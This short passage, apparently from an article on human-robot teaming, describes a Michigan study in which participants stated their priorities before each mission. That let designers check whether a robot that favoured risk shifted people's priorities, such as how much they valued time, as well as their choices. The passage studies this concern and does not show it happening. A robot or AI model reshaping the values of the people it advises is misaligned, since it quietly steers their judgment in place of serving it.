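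The Michigan participants stated their priorities before each mission, so designers could at least check whether such drift occurs. If participants rated time as more important after working with a robot that favoured risk, the robot's advice may have changed their priorities as well as their choices.
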